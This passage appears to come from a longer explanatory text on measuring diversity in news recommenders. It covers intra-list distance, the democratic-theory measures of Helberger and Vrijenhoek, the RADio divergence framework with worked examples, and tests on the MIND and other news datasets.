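| Recipes, ingredients and instructions | 58 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.46 | Yes |

The scores matched people's perceptions in two of the four studies, and the distance that worked for films failed for recipes. In the film study where the scores matched, similarity score and perceived diversity had a moderate correlation of −0.39. Even in the two studies with a match, participants could distinguish only the most repetitive list and rated the other two about the same. The two studies that used descriptions were small, so the genre study may have missed a real effect. Still, the genre result is awkward, because participants named genre more often than anything else when asked how they had judged the films.

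Two other findings support the formula. Participants rated the two least similar items in a list as less alike than the list as a whole, which suggests they judged more than the extremes. Reordering the items made no detectable difference, although an earlier study using twelve films found signs of an effect.

Starke, Larsen and Trattner (2021), in *Predicting Feature-based Similarity in the News Domain Using Human Judgments*, found that similarity scores matched people's judgements less well for news articles than for films and recipes. In later experiments, reported in *Examining the merits of feature-specific similarity functions in the news domain*, comparing the articles' full text came closest to human judgement. The match was better when two articles were alike than when they were not. This is a problem for intra-list distance, because most pairs in a diverse list are unlike each other.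 The score is probably better at spotting near-duplicates than at ranking two lists that are both fairly varied.

### What Aftenposten measured instead

In their test of personalisation, Holzleitner and colleagues reported the Gini index, the section mix and a measure of coverage, but not intra-list distance. They calculated the Gini index for a whole group of subscribers at once, so its fall concerns what Napoli called horizontal diversity. If half the readers saw only sport and the other half only politics, the group's index over those two sections would be 0.

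The change in the section mix was modest. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one, was about 0.10 between personalisation and the sections readers were shown, and about 0.05 for the sections they clicked. The order of the sections is more informative. With personalisation, local news from Oslo fell from the third most displayed section to the eighth, and readers' debate rose from eighth to sixth. Politics dropped out of the top ten, and football came in.

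Political reports may also appear under national news, so this doesn't prove that readers saw less politics. But a Gini index would stay the same if football and politics swapped article counts, and an editor would care about that change.

Coverage meant the share of displayed articles that at least one reader in the group clicked. On an average day the personalised group saw 245 different articles and clicked 229 of them, while the other group saw 142 and clicked 128. Average daily coverage was 93.8% in the personalised group and 90.2% in the other. Both percentages are high partly because one click among thousands of readers is enough, and partly because the researchers left out articles that nobody clicked during the whole test. The difference in the number of articles displayed is more informative. Personalisation put many more articles in front of at least one reader, although the average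 reader saw fewer of them over the month (19.8 instead of 22.5).

### Why researchers keep using intra-list distance

Intra-list distance works for any items between which a distance can be defined, so the same code can score books, songs and news. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) count it among the foundational measures of descriptive diversity, meaning how much the items in a list differ, regardless of which differences matter. They contrast descriptive diversity with normative diversity, which depends on whether a list serves a social or democratic goal. A research team can use a descriptive score without first agreeing on such a goal.

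Intra-list distance also takes little computation. A list of ten articles needs 45 comparisons, which are quick to make if the publisher already stores an embedding for each article. Nobody has to label viewpoints or question readers. The measure does catch the problem that first worried researchers. Jonas's ten football stories would score 0 with topic labels, and probably low with text distance too.

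Results from different studies are less comparable than their shared formula suggests, because the formula can be used with different distances. Jesse and colleagues list distances built from Amazon's book categories, film genres, food ingredients and listeners' tags for musicians. A score of 0.7 from one of these can't be compared directly with a 0.7 from another. Comparisons are sound only when two studies use the same distance on similar material, as when two recommenders choose from the same day's articles.

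### What the score misses in news

The generic design suited the problems it was built for. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) give the example of someone who types "orange" into a search engine. The engine can't know which meaning the person intends, so any kind of variety helps, and good results cover the colour, the fruit, the telecoms company, the Dutch royal family and the river in Namibia. They argue that measures general enough for every sort of recommender lose specificity, because these measures aren't based on what media law or democratic theory means by diversity.

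In the rent-cap example, replacing "Landlords attack rent cap" in the mixed-voices list with a recipe for plum cake, filed under food, raises intra-list distance from 0.50 to 0.83 with topic labels and from 0.83 to 0.94 with headline words. Entropy rises from 0.81 to 1.50. By all three measures the list becomes more diverse, although the reader has lost the only article that opposes the cap. A better distance function could help, for instance one that sets opposing positions far apart, but then the measure is no longer easy to apply, because someone has to identify the positions.

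A second weakness is that R is the formula's only input, so the score does not reflect the day's events. On the morning after a general election, a sensible list of ten might contain six election reports and four articles on four other topics. With topic labels, that list scores 0.67, while a list of ten articles on ten different topics, none of them the election, scores 1. Detecting that omission requires comparing the list with something outside it, such as the candidate pool or a target distribution (the mix of topics or voices that the publisher wants).

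The score also does not account for what the reader has already seen. If a reader gets the same ten articles on Monday and Tuesday, both lists get the same score. Vargas and Castells treat this as a separate property, novelty, which is how much an item differs from what a person has seen before, while diversity is how much the items in a list differ from one another. They measure novelty similarly, by averaging the distance between each recommended item and the items in the user's history. A list can be high in novelty for Jonas and still low in diversity. Ten articles about the city budget would be unlike almost everything he read last month, but with topic labels their intra-list distance is 0, the same as for his ten football stories.

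## Five measures derived from four theories of democracy

Replacing the only article against Carrow's rent cap with a plum cake recipe increased intra-list distance. Anyone who thinks the list got worse must have some idea of what diversity is for. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) takes that idea from theories of democracy. Helberger, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues that diverse news matters because it helps people act as citizens, so the right kind of diversity depends on what one expects citizens to do.

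European media policy had already taken a similar position. In *Diversity by design*, a paper for the Canadian government, Helberger, Moeller and Vrijenhoek (2020) point out that the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, regards diversity as a means of promoting critical debate and wider democratic participation. This position doesn't specify how much diversity these goals require, or what should be diverse.

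### What four theories expect of citizens

In Helberger's account, the news media's job is to inform people and to provide a forum where opposing ideas meet. A recommender can inform people well and still damage that forum, because the more closely it fits each reader, the less readers have in common.

Liberal theorists ask the least of citizens. People should vote, respect each other's rights and otherwise spend their time as they like, while politicians and experts do most of the political work. The news serves as a burglar alarm, alerting people when something needs their attention. A liberal recommender therefore follows readers' interests, covers the main issues before an election, and lets readers choose how it works. It also protects their privacy and avoids nudging them. Jonas's ten football stories are acceptable if he chose them freely and can learn what needs his attention some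 other way, for instance from the general front page. Helberger even suggests that a filter bubble (a selection so personal that it shuts out everything else) could help experts deepen their expertise.

Participatory theorists expect people to help run their community and to put its interests before their own. So by their standard, Jonas shouldn't ignore the rent cap, and the recommender should draw his attention to it, perhaps with a short, plainly written article that encourages him to get involved. The recommendations should also cover all the significant groups in society.

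In a deliberative democracy, citizens form their opinions by discussing them. They should listen to opposing arguments as equals and be ready to change their minds. The recommender should present rival positions in a calm tone and give them equal room. Personalisation can help by identifying arguments a reader has not yet seen. For example, a Carrow tenant who has read only articles in favour of the cap would be shown the landlords' arguments.

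Critical theorists object that calm, reasoned debate favours people who are comfortable with it and hides inequality. They want citizens to hear marginalised voices and to question those in power. A recommender based on this theory would promote stories such as that of a family renting without a contract, including stories told in an angry or personal tone. Helberger only sketches this fourth theory, and concludes that "there is no gold standard" for democratic recommenders.

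### Five things to count

Vrijenhoek and colleagues derived five measures from the four theories. The team of computer scientists, communication scholars and legal experts included a member from the Dutch broadcaster RTL. Unlike intra-list distance, each measure compares a recommended list with something outside it. In the formulas below, p is the candidate pool, q is the recommended list and r is the reader's history.

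**Calibration** compares the mix of articles in the list with the mix the reader has chosen in the past. The formula comes from a 2018 paper on film recommendation by Harald Steck:

Calibration(r, q) = Σ r(c|u) × log [r(c|u) / q̃(c|u)]

Here r(c|u) is the share of category c in reader u's history, and q̃(c|u) is its share in the list, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. For each category, the formula divides the first share by the second, takes the logarithm and multiplies the result by the first share. The sum over all categories is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ. It is 0 for identical distributions and has no fixed upper limit.

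Suppose nine-tenths of Jonas's past reading was football and one-tenth politics. A list with nine football stories and one political story scores 0. Ten football stories score 0.37 (with natural logarithms) if the adjustment mixes 1% of his history into the list's shares, and 0.60 if it mixes in 0.1%. The size of the adjustment can therefore change the score a lot. Vrijenhoek and colleagues report the median over all readers because a few extreme scores would distort an average.

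Calibration also covers style, since a doctor might want difficult articles on medicine and simple ones on politics. The measure needs a topic and a complexity score for every article, plus each reader's history, which depends partly on what the site showed that reader earlier.

**Fragmentation** shows how far readers see different news events. It requires software or people to group articles into story chains, meaning sets of articles about the same event. Two readers who get opposite opinions on the rent cap still share a story. The formula starts from rank-biased overlap, a measure of the similarity of two ordered lists:

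Fragmentation = 1 − (1 − s) × Σ sᵈ⁻¹ × A_d

A_d is the proportion of stories that the two lists share in their first d places, and the sum runs over every depth d. The parameter s lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives more weight to the top of the list. Suppose Anna's first three stories are the rent cap, the hospital closure and the cup final. With s at 0.5, a reader who gets the rent cap, the cup final and transfer news, in that order, has a Fragmentation score of 0.21 with her. Another reader gets the cup final, transfer news and the rent cap. This reader shares the same two stories with Anna but scores 0.83, because their lists have nothing in common until third place. (The formula is for endless lists, so both figures assume that the overlap continues at the same rate further down.)

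The final score is the average over all pairs of readers. The 1.1 million readers in the Ekstra Bladet log would make about 600 billion pairs, so Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using a sample.

**Activation** is meant to show whether the articles encourage readers to act. It uses a sentiment analysis tool, which scores a text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The measure ignores the sign and compares the average strength of feeling in the list with the average in the pool:

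Activation(p, q) = (|polarity(q)| − |polarity(p)|) / 2

If the average is 0.6 in the list and 0.4 in the pool, Activation is 0.1, which means the recommender favours emotional articles. Vrijenhoek and colleagues give the range as −1 to 1, but halving the difference limits it to between −0.5 and 0.5. Calculating Activation requires only the article texts and a sentiment tool that works in their language.

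**Representation** concerns the opinions in the list, whoever holds them. It uses the same divergence as Calibration:

Representation(p, q) = Σ p(o) × log [p(o) / q̃(o|u)]

Here p(o) is the desired share of opinion o, and q̃(o|u) is its share in the list for reader u. Depending on the theory, the desired share can be the opinion's share in the pool (reflective), the same share for every opinion (equal), or a share that reverses the pool's proportions (inverse). A value of 0 means that the list matches the desired shares.

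Someone first has to find the opinions in each article and decide how they relate to one another, a task Vrijenhoek and colleagues call extremely complex even for humans. As a stopgap, they propose counting politicians and their parties using fixed lists or Wikidata, a public database. In the rent-cap example, this count would leave out tenants and landlords unless they also held party posts.

**Alternative Voices** concerns who appears in the news. It compares people from minority or marginalised groups with everyone else:

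Alternative Voices = (q⁺ / p⁺) / (q⁻ / p⁻)

The plus sign stands for mentions of people from these groups and the minus sign for mentions of other people. A score of 1 means the recommender has kept the pool's proportions. According to the published explanation, a score above 1 means more people from the majority, but under the formula it means fewer.

Averaging is also a problem. Suppose Carrow's pool contains 40 mentions of minority people and 360 of others. A list with one mention of each kind scores (1/40) / (1/360) = 9. If eight other lists mention only majority people, they each score 0, and the average of the nine lists is 1. This looks like perfect balance, although eight of the nine readers saw no minority people.

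Deciding who belongs to a minority is harder than calculating the measure. There is no internationally agreed definition, and software that guesses gender or ethnicity from names can misclassify people, including transgender people. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that any recommender that promotes some voices over others must disclose its criteria and methods. They also acknowledge that a mention alone proves little, because an article may describe someone negatively or only from another person's perspective.

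### What each theory expects of each measure

The 2021 paper sets out the following expectations. A dash means that the measure isn't relevant to the theory.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | Close match | Loose match | – | – |
| Calibration, style | Close match | Close match | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
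| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | Medium | High |

The original table has "High" where this one has "Close match", even though a close match produces a score near zero. In the 2026 thesis, Vrijenhoek prints the table twice more with "Low" in the same places. Both labels mean a close match, but a developer who read one table using the other's explanation would steer the recommender away from a close match.

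"Medium" and "High" have no numeric values either. Vrijenhoek and colleagues advise scoring a recommender that picks articles at random, which gives a publisher some sense of scale because a random list mostly reproduces the pool. Someone still has to decide how far above the random score "High" begins.

### Reflecting opinion or giving every view equal room

The Representation row contains a direct conflict. Suppose the pool's articles on the rent cap quote supporters of the cap, supporters of a weaker cap and opponents of any cap in the ratio 4:2:1. Three recommenders each show 21 quotations.

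| Supporters, weaker cap, opponents | Reflective target | Equal target | Inverse target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 6, 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3, 6, 12 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0 |

Each list fully meets one standard and fails the other two. Better software cannot remove this conflict, and Vrijenhoek accepts that a recommender cannot satisfy all the theories at once.

Jan van Cuilenburg, a Dutch communication scholar, described the first two targets in 1999, before news recommenders were common. He contrasted reflection, where media give views room in proportion to their support in society, with openness, where all views get equal room. Unless support is evenly spread, moving toward one target means moving away from the other. The judges who reviewed the FCC's index had a similar disagreement about equal shares for television stations. The inverse target goes beyond both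 reflection and openness by giving the least common views the most room.

Reflection in van Cuilenburg's sense also requires knowing what society thinks. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that a reflective score of 0 shows that the opinions are representative of society, but their formula compares recommendations with the pool. If Carrow's daily newspaper quotes mostly supporters of the cap while most residents oppose it, a recommender can get a perfect score by repeating that imbalance. Vrijenhoek and colleagues list bias in the pool among the general limits of their method. A survey or election result could supply a better target for some questions.

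In a 2020 preprint, Vrijenhoek and colleagues wrote that under the deliberative theory, the recommendations had to cover the whole range of opinions only when taken together, not in each reader's list. The published version drops this remark and keeps a formula that scores each list separately and then averages the scores. If a third of readers see only supporters, another third only opponents and the rest only people in between, the three positions are equally represented overall, but every list scores badly. The formula fits the theory better than the remark did, since readers can't weigh arguments they haven't seen.

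### Whether the measures follow from the theories

Some of the links between the measures and the theories are convincing. If citizens need to discuss the same problems, it makes sense to check whether they see the same stories, and Fragmentation does this without requiring everyone to read the same article. Equal Representation also follows closely from Helberger's account of deliberation, because Helberger explicitly prefers equality to proportionality there.

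The participatory target is less certain because the table and text of Helberger's article differ. The summary table calls for "inclusive and proportional representation" of the main political viewpoints, but the text says that participatory theorists value inclusiveness instead of representativeness, and equality instead of proportionality. Vrijenhoek and colleagues followed the table. A team that followed the text could reasonably put "equal" in the participatory column, and this measure would then have the same target for the participatory and deliberative theories.

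In the liberal column, "any value" would describe the theory better than "high" for Fragmentation. Liberal theorists allow readers to specialise, but they have no reason to want fragmentation for its own sake, and it is at most a by-product of readers' choices. If everyone in Carrow freely chose to follow the rent cap story, Fragmentation would be low and liberals would have no reason to object. A recommender that sent people random articles would score high without serving anyone's autonomy. The five measures also leave out the things Helberger puts at the centre of a liberal recommender, such as privacy and control over the settings.

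For the critical theory, the published table has a dash under Fragmentation, but the text gives a low score as the target, so that everyone notices imbalances of power. Yet Helberger suggests that separate spaces can help marginalised people join forces and find the courage to speak, which is a reason to tolerate some fragmentation.

Inverse Representation follows least well from the theory behind it. Critical theorists care about people whom the powerful ignore, but the formula favours rare opinions, whoever holds them. In the rent-cap example, the rarest opinion is opposition to any cap, so the inverse target would give Carrow's landlords the largest share of the quotations. Alternative Voices would have to correct this, which it can do only if the landlords don't count as a marginalised group. Vrijenhoek and colleagues also don't specify how to reverse the proportions. Turning 4:2:1 into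 1:2:4 gives the opponents 57% of the quotations, while subtracting each share from 1 and rescaling gives them 43%.

Calibration is an imperfect measure for the participatory theory. Under that theory, recommendations should match a reader's interests only loosely, so that the reader also sees other subjects. But a list of ten celebrity stories would also be a loose match for Jonas, and he would learn nothing about the city budget from it. Checking directly for political news would fit the theory's purpose better.

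Of the five measures, Activation captures its underlying concept least well. Psychologists separate valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is, from arousal, which is how strongly it stirs people. Vrijenhoek and colleagues want to measure arousal, but they estimate it from the strength of the valence. An obituary full of grief could score high without prompting anyone to act. An article titled "Council hears residents on rent cap at seven tonight" would score close to zero, although it is more useful to someone who wants to act. Praise and anger in the same text can also cancel each other out in a single score. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes emotional text stirs readers and that stirred readers act, and they note that anger makes some people act and others withdraw. Only experiments with readers can test these assumptions.

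The deliberative theory includes an idea that none of the measures captures. For Helberger, a truly diverse recommendation challenges a reader with views that are new to that reader. Equal Representation sets the same target for a tenant who has read twenty articles in favour of the cap and a landlord who has read twenty against it. A measure closer to Helberger's idea would compare the opinions in today's list with those in the reader's history, much as Calibration does with topics, and score the list higher when they differ.

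Vrijenhoek and colleagues present the measures as a starting point for discussion. They say that only Fragmentation accounts for article order, that the divergence treats all opinions as equally far apart, and that the validity of the measures still needs work. They also warn of the "formalism trap", the mistaken belief that a formula can capture the full meaning of a contested social concept. Their remedy is to publish how they calculated each score and how to interpret it. A later common formula solves some of the technical problems by putting the measures on one scale and accounting for order, but it does not settle whether each target is right for its theory.

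### Who may choose the theory

Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of theory to the media company. It should choose with its editors and in line with its mission, then pick the measures that apply and decide how much weight to give them relative to accuracy. Helberger and colleagues expect liberal recommenders on social media and many commercial news sites, and participatory or deliberative ones at quality newspapers. They think a critical recommender is unlikely to survive in a market but might suit a public broadcaster.

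Letting the publisher choose the theory isn't quite neutral between the theories. Liberals would let readers decide how their own news is selected, while participatory theorists, as Helberger reports, want the community to be the final judge of good journalism. A publisher that adopted the participatory theory at a private management meeting would therefore be going against that theory by leaving the community out of the decision.

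Vrijenhoek argues in the 2026 thesis for starting with editors, who are trained to balance the news, and bringing readers in later. The thesis cites studies in which readers struggled to tell diversified recommendations from ordinary ones, overestimated how much news they read, and rarely used the controls they had. These are good reasons not to make readers balance their own news. But someone who never changes the settings can still have a view on whether a newspaper should give minorities more room, so the findings don't justify leaving readers out of the choice of theory.

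A publisher interested only in clicks could also call its recommender liberal without changing it. Vrijenhoek notes that most current recommenders already fit the liberal theory inadvertently, and that companies could adjust flexible measures to suit themselves. But Vrijenhoek also argues that defining a measure forces a company to say exactly what it values, and that outsiders can then criticise the definition without seeing any code. This advantage depends on the company publishing the definition. Outsiders would also have to check Helberger's other conditions for a liberal recommender, including independence from advertisers, because a recommender that manipulates readers could still match their past reading perfectly.

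Sax (2022), in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, objects that work on news recommenders relies on a narrow set of theories, mostly liberal and deliberative, and neglects agonism. Agonists such as the political theorist Chantal Mouffe hold that conflict between political views never goes away, and that democracy should give people ways to contest apparent consensus. This view shifts attention from the articles in a list to the power of whoever runs the recommender. In their preprint, Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledged that their measures don't capture how much contestation a recommendation provokes. They suggested counting replies and shares, which is possible only after publication.

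Sax cites Lincoln Dahlberg, who argues that Mouffe reads the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the main source of deliberative theory, too narrowly. On Dahlberg's reading, Habermas's account has room for conflict and emotional speech. If Dahlberg is right, the "Low" for Activation in the deliberative column is too strict, and an angry tenant's letter belongs in a deliberative recommender too.

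## Comparing a recommendation with a target distribution

The five measures were awkward to use together because each had its own scale. An exact match scored 0 on Calibration but 1 on Alternative Voices. Four of the five also ignored the order of the articles. In *RADio* (short for "rank-aware divergence"), Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) replaced the five measures with a single calculation, partly because they thought editors were less likely to adopt scores that are hard to explain. Their extended version, RADio* (2024), has more tests and a longer discussion of the choices involved.

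The score is the divergence between two distributions. One describes the recommended list, for example the share of its articles that mention each political party. The other describes the standard, which can be the candidate pool, the reader's history, another reader's list, or a mix the publisher chooses, such as each party's share of seats in parliament. The five measures keep their earlier standards, and three of them (Activation, Representation and Alternative Voices) use the candidate pool.

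### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

Calibration and Representation originally used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has two drawbacks. It becomes infinite if the list lacks a category that the target contains, so it needs an adjustment. It also changes if the two distributions are swapped, which makes little sense when comparing two readers, because neither is the target for the other.

The RADio team preferred the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

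m(x) = [p(x) + q(x)] / 2

JS(p, q) = ½ × Σ p(x) × log₂ [p(x) / m(x)] + ½ × Σ q(x) × log₂ [q(x) / m(x)]

score = √JS(p, q)

Here p(x) is the share of category x in the target and q(x) is its share in the list. A term counts as 0 if the share in front of the logarithm is 0. The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. The square root makes the score a mathematical distance, so swapping two lists doesn't change the score between them, and going through a third list is never shorter than going directly. It also makes small differences look larger. For example, a divergence of 0.01 becomes a score of 0.10. Two teams therefore can't compare results if only one of them takes the root.

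The new formula is much less sensitive to the adjustment for missing categories. RADio still uses a small adjustment, which mixes a little of each distribution into the other. On the old Calibration measure, Jonas's ten football stories scored 0.37 with a 1% adjustment and 0.60 with a 0.1% adjustment. With the same two adjustments, the new scores are 0.22 and 0.23.

### Four questions behind every score

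In the 2026 thesis, Vrijenhoek reduces the design of a measure to four questions:

- Which aspect of the articles should the measure cover?
- Which target distribution should it use?
- Should the divergence be low, high or something in between?
- Should the order of the articles count?

To measure Representation, a publisher might compare mentions of political parties with a target based on the parties' strength in government, aiming for a low score. It might also give earlier articles more weight because readers are more likely to see them.

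If order counts, each article gets a weight of 1 divided by its position. A party's share of the list is then the total weight of its articles divided by the total weight of all articles. In a list of ten, the first article has 34% of the weight, the second 17% and the last 3%. The discount used in normalised discounted cumulative gain, the accuracy metric, falls more slowly with position and would give the first article 22%. The RADio team chose the steeper discount because readers of news sites look at only a small part of what is on offer. A publisher that records how far its readers scroll could replace this assumption with real figures.

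The same weights apply to a reader's history, where recent articles count more than old ones. A candidate pool usually has no meaningful order, so all its articles count equally.

### Two lists and a parliament

Suppose party A has 50% of the seats in a parliament, B has 30%, C has 15% and D has 5%. A newspaper's recommender produces two versions of a list of ten political articles, each about one party. The sorted list starts with the largest party and runs A, A, A, A, A, B, B, B, C, D. The rotating list takes the parties in turn and runs A, B, C, D, A, B, C, D, A, B.

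Ignoring order, the parties' shares are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% in the sorted list, and 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% in the rotating list. Scoring the sorted list against the seats in parliament is quick because A and B match exactly and add nothing:

- Party C has 0.15 of the seats and 0.10 of the list, and the average is 0.125. Its terms are 0.15 × log₂(0.15 / 0.125) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10 / 0.125) = 0.0073.
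- Party D has 0.05 of the seats and 0.10 of the list, and the average is 0.075. Its terms are 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.075) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10 / 0.075) = 0.0123.

The sum is 0.0195. Half of that is 0.0098, and the square root is 0.10.

The table gives the scores for three targets. The proportional target matches each party's share of seats, the equal target gives each party 25%, and the inverse target reverses the seat shares, so that A gets 5% and D gets 50%. Lower scores mean a closer match.

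| Target | Sorted list, order ignored | Rotating list, order ignored | Sorted list, order counted | Rotating list, order counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (50, 30, 15, 5) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Equal (25, 25, 25, 25) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Inverse (5, 15, 30, 50) | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The articles are the same in every row, but if order is ignored, the sorted list is better for a publisher that wants to reflect parliament, and the rotating list is better for the other two targets.

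Taking order into account reverses the result for the proportional target. The first five places hold 78% of the weight, and in the sorted list they all go to party A, which has only half the seats. In the rotating list the weighted shares are 45%, 26%, 16% and 13%, which is fairly close to the parties' shares of the seats. The answer to the fourth question therefore decides which list is better here, though a team could easily treat it as a technical detail.

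The sorted list's 0.10 is also the best score that any ten such articles can get against the seats when order is ignored, because matching a 15% share would take one and a half articles. Short lists therefore have some divergence that no recommender can avoid, and a publisher shouldn't compare scores for a list of five with scores for a list of twenty.

A publisher might also let software choose the articles that lower the score. Vrijenhoek describes a reranker, a program that reorders a recommender's output, which fills one place at a time with whichever article brings the list closest to the target. With parliament as the target, it could put an article about the largest party at the top of every list. Each list would score well, but the page would be monotonous and would always favour that party. Vrijenhoek connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a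 good measure once it becomes a target. Scoring a reader's lists together over a week would let the reranker vary which party comes first.

### What the distance cannot show

A divergence measures how much two distributions differ, but not in which direction. Suppose 10% of the people mentioned in a pool belong to a minority. A list in which 31% of the people mentioned belong to the minority and a list that mentions nobody from the minority both score 0.23 on the new Alternative Voices measure. The 2021 formula distinguished between these lists, giving them 4.0 and 0. Activation no longer shows direction either, so a list much calmer than the pool can now score as high as a much angrier one.

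This is a serious problem for the critical theory of democracy, for which the expected value of both measures is "high". A recommender that removed every marginalised voice would move in the recommended direction. Within the framework, a team can avoid this by writing down the mix it wants, say 30% minority voices, using that as the target and aiming for a low score.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that the new formula, like the old one, treats all categories as equally different. If C and D are both left-wing parties, replacing an article about C with one about D changes the score as much as replacing it with one about a far-right party of D's size. In Stirling's terms, the score covers variety and balance but not disparity. Numerical features such as reading difficulty cause a related problem, because a team has to sort them into bins first. With bins 0.1 wide, articles scoring 0.19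 and 0.21 for emotional tone count as completely different, while articles scoring 0.21 and 0.29 count as the same.

### The test on Microsoft News data

The RADio team tested the framework on the Microsoft News Dataset (MIND), which records what a million readers of MSN News saw and clicked in October and November 2019. They compared six recommenders. Four were neural networks (LSTUR, NAML, NPA and NRMS) that learn from the logs to predict clicks. The other two were simple baselines, one that ranked articles by total clicks and one that chose them at random.

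MIND contains topic categories but nothing about parties, tone or minorities, so the team built what they call an enrichment pipeline to add this information. It downloaded the full articles through the links in the dataset and processed them in five steps:

1. A readability formula scored how difficult each text was.
2. A clustering program grouped articles published within three days of each other into stories, based on the words they shared.
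3. A sentiment tool scored the strength of feeling.
4. Another program found the names of people, organisations and places.
5. A matching program looked up the names in Wikidata to find politicians and parties.

The last two steps can easily go wrong. In *RADio-* (2024), a paper on a simplified version of the software, Vrijenhoek notes that a program may recognise "Barack Obama" but miss "President Obama", and that an election can make the list of politicians out of date. The team had no human-labelled articles to check the results against. They defined a minority voice even more crudely, as any person the program could not link to a Wikipedia page. That rule could count a rich landlord in Carrow as a minority voice but would exclude a famous campaigner for minority rights. The team called this approach "largely oversimplified" and used it only to show how the calculation works.

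The main scores cover the first ten articles in each list and take order into account.

| Measure | Four neural recommenders | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration, complexity | 0.35–0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative Voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
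| Intra-list distance, text | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 | not calculated |

The results are clearest for topics, where the neural recommenders stayed closer to readers' past interests than the baselines did, as one would expect of systems trained to predict clicks. But the neural recommenders barely differed from one another, and their intra-list distances were also similar.

The random recommender had the highest divergence on every measure. That makes sense for Calibration, because a random choice doesn't depend on the reader. It is odd for the three measures that use the pool, since a random selection should mirror the pool on average. This may be partly because RADio scores each list separately, and a short list can differ a lot from the pool by chance. But the neural recommenders' lists were just as short. The random selection also ran later in the pipeline than the others, which may have contributed.

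Vrijenhoek and colleagues imagine a publisher that wants a small section called "A different perspective", based on the critical theory. The publisher would look for high scores on Representation and Alternative Voices, and the random recommender has the highest. The researchers don't recommend using it, and suggest that developers instead adjust the algorithms or optimise for the measures directly. The scores also need to be read with caution because they have no direction, so they don't show whether the random lists contained more or fewer unfamiliar voices than the pool.

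### Choices that changed the scores

The team repeated the test with different settings. The Jensen-Shannon divergence separated the neural recommenders from the baselines more clearly than the Kullback-Leibler divergence did. The 2024 paper states that both divergences rank the recommenders in the same order, but the published scores give different rankings in two cases. On Representation, for example, the most-popular recommender has the lowest score with Kullback-Leibler and the third lowest with Jensen-Shannon. The gaps are small, and the Kullback-Leibler scores come from a sample of 35,000 readers, so these differences in ranking may be noise.

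LSTUR and the most-popular recommender had similar Fragmentation when the measure ignored the order of articles. When order was taken into account, LSTUR's lists differed more from reader to reader than the most-popular recommender's did. Lengthening the list beyond about ten articles had little effect, because later positions have so little weight.

MIND rarely lists more than 20 candidate articles per visit, and the recommenders only rank them. If the team scored the whole list and ignored order, the three measures that use the pool would always be 0, because the list and the pool would be the same. The test is therefore better evidence of which articles a recommender puts first than of which ones it would choose from a day's full output.

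The 2024 paper examines the design choices within one measure, topic Calibration, on six days of data. It does not use MIND's validation data, which researchers use to check trained models, because they cover only one day and a single day can be misleading. Sport received 25% of the clicks that day, compared with 13% over the six days.

Replacing broad categories such as "sports" with narrow ones such as American football raised the average score from around 0.6 to around 0.8, because the same recommendations matched readers' histories less well on the finer scale. Counting the top five articles from each reader's earlier lists, with more weight on recent ones, lowered the score over time by 0.06 on average for the neural recommenders and by 0.03 for the random one. Some of that fall comes from counting more articles, since a larger set is more likely to include the smaller categories. Scores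 were also lower for readers with longer histories, so a publisher that gained many new subscribers might see its Calibration worsen even if its recommender had not changed.

An overall average hides readers for whom the system works badly. The team therefore also averaged the scores for each reader, which lets a publisher find readers whose lists never match their interests and check what they have in common. In another variant, they compared each list with the publisher's whole output instead of the reader's history. This could show which readers get a selection very different from that output.

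Because no score is good in itself, *RADio-* recommends judging a recommender against a baseline. Another approach is to state the desired score in advance. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a recommender on data from Ekstra Bladet, lists target values with its results and ranks the recommenders by how close they come to those values. The targets for intra-list distance and the Gini index are not the usual 1 and 0, because the mix of articles the researchers wanted would not produce those extremes.

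### What the public datasets leave out

Most researchers have no access to publishers' own records and have to use the few datasets that publishers release. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025), in *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems*, found 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommendation model. Of these, 57% used the MIND dataset.

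| Dataset | Publisher | Period | Papers | Article text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | MSN News, an aggregator with mostly American news | 12 October to 22 November 2019 | 98 | Title, abstract and a dead link |
| Adressa | Adresseavisen, a Norwegian local newspaper | 1 January to 31 March 2017 | 31 | Title and a dead link |
| EB-NeRD | Ekstra Bladet | 27 April to 8 June 2023 | 9 | Full text |
| Globo | G1, a Brazilian news portal | 1 to 16 October 2017 | 6 | Only numerical codes |

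None of the four datasets covers a national election. Ekstra Bladet chose its six weeks to avoid elections and holidays, which might cause unusual behaviour. That suits a test of click prediction, but party balance matters most during an election. According to several of the theories behind the measures, news also changes people slowly, for instance by making them more tolerant, and a few weeks are too short to show that. In MIND, only 20% of visits come from readers with five or more visits.

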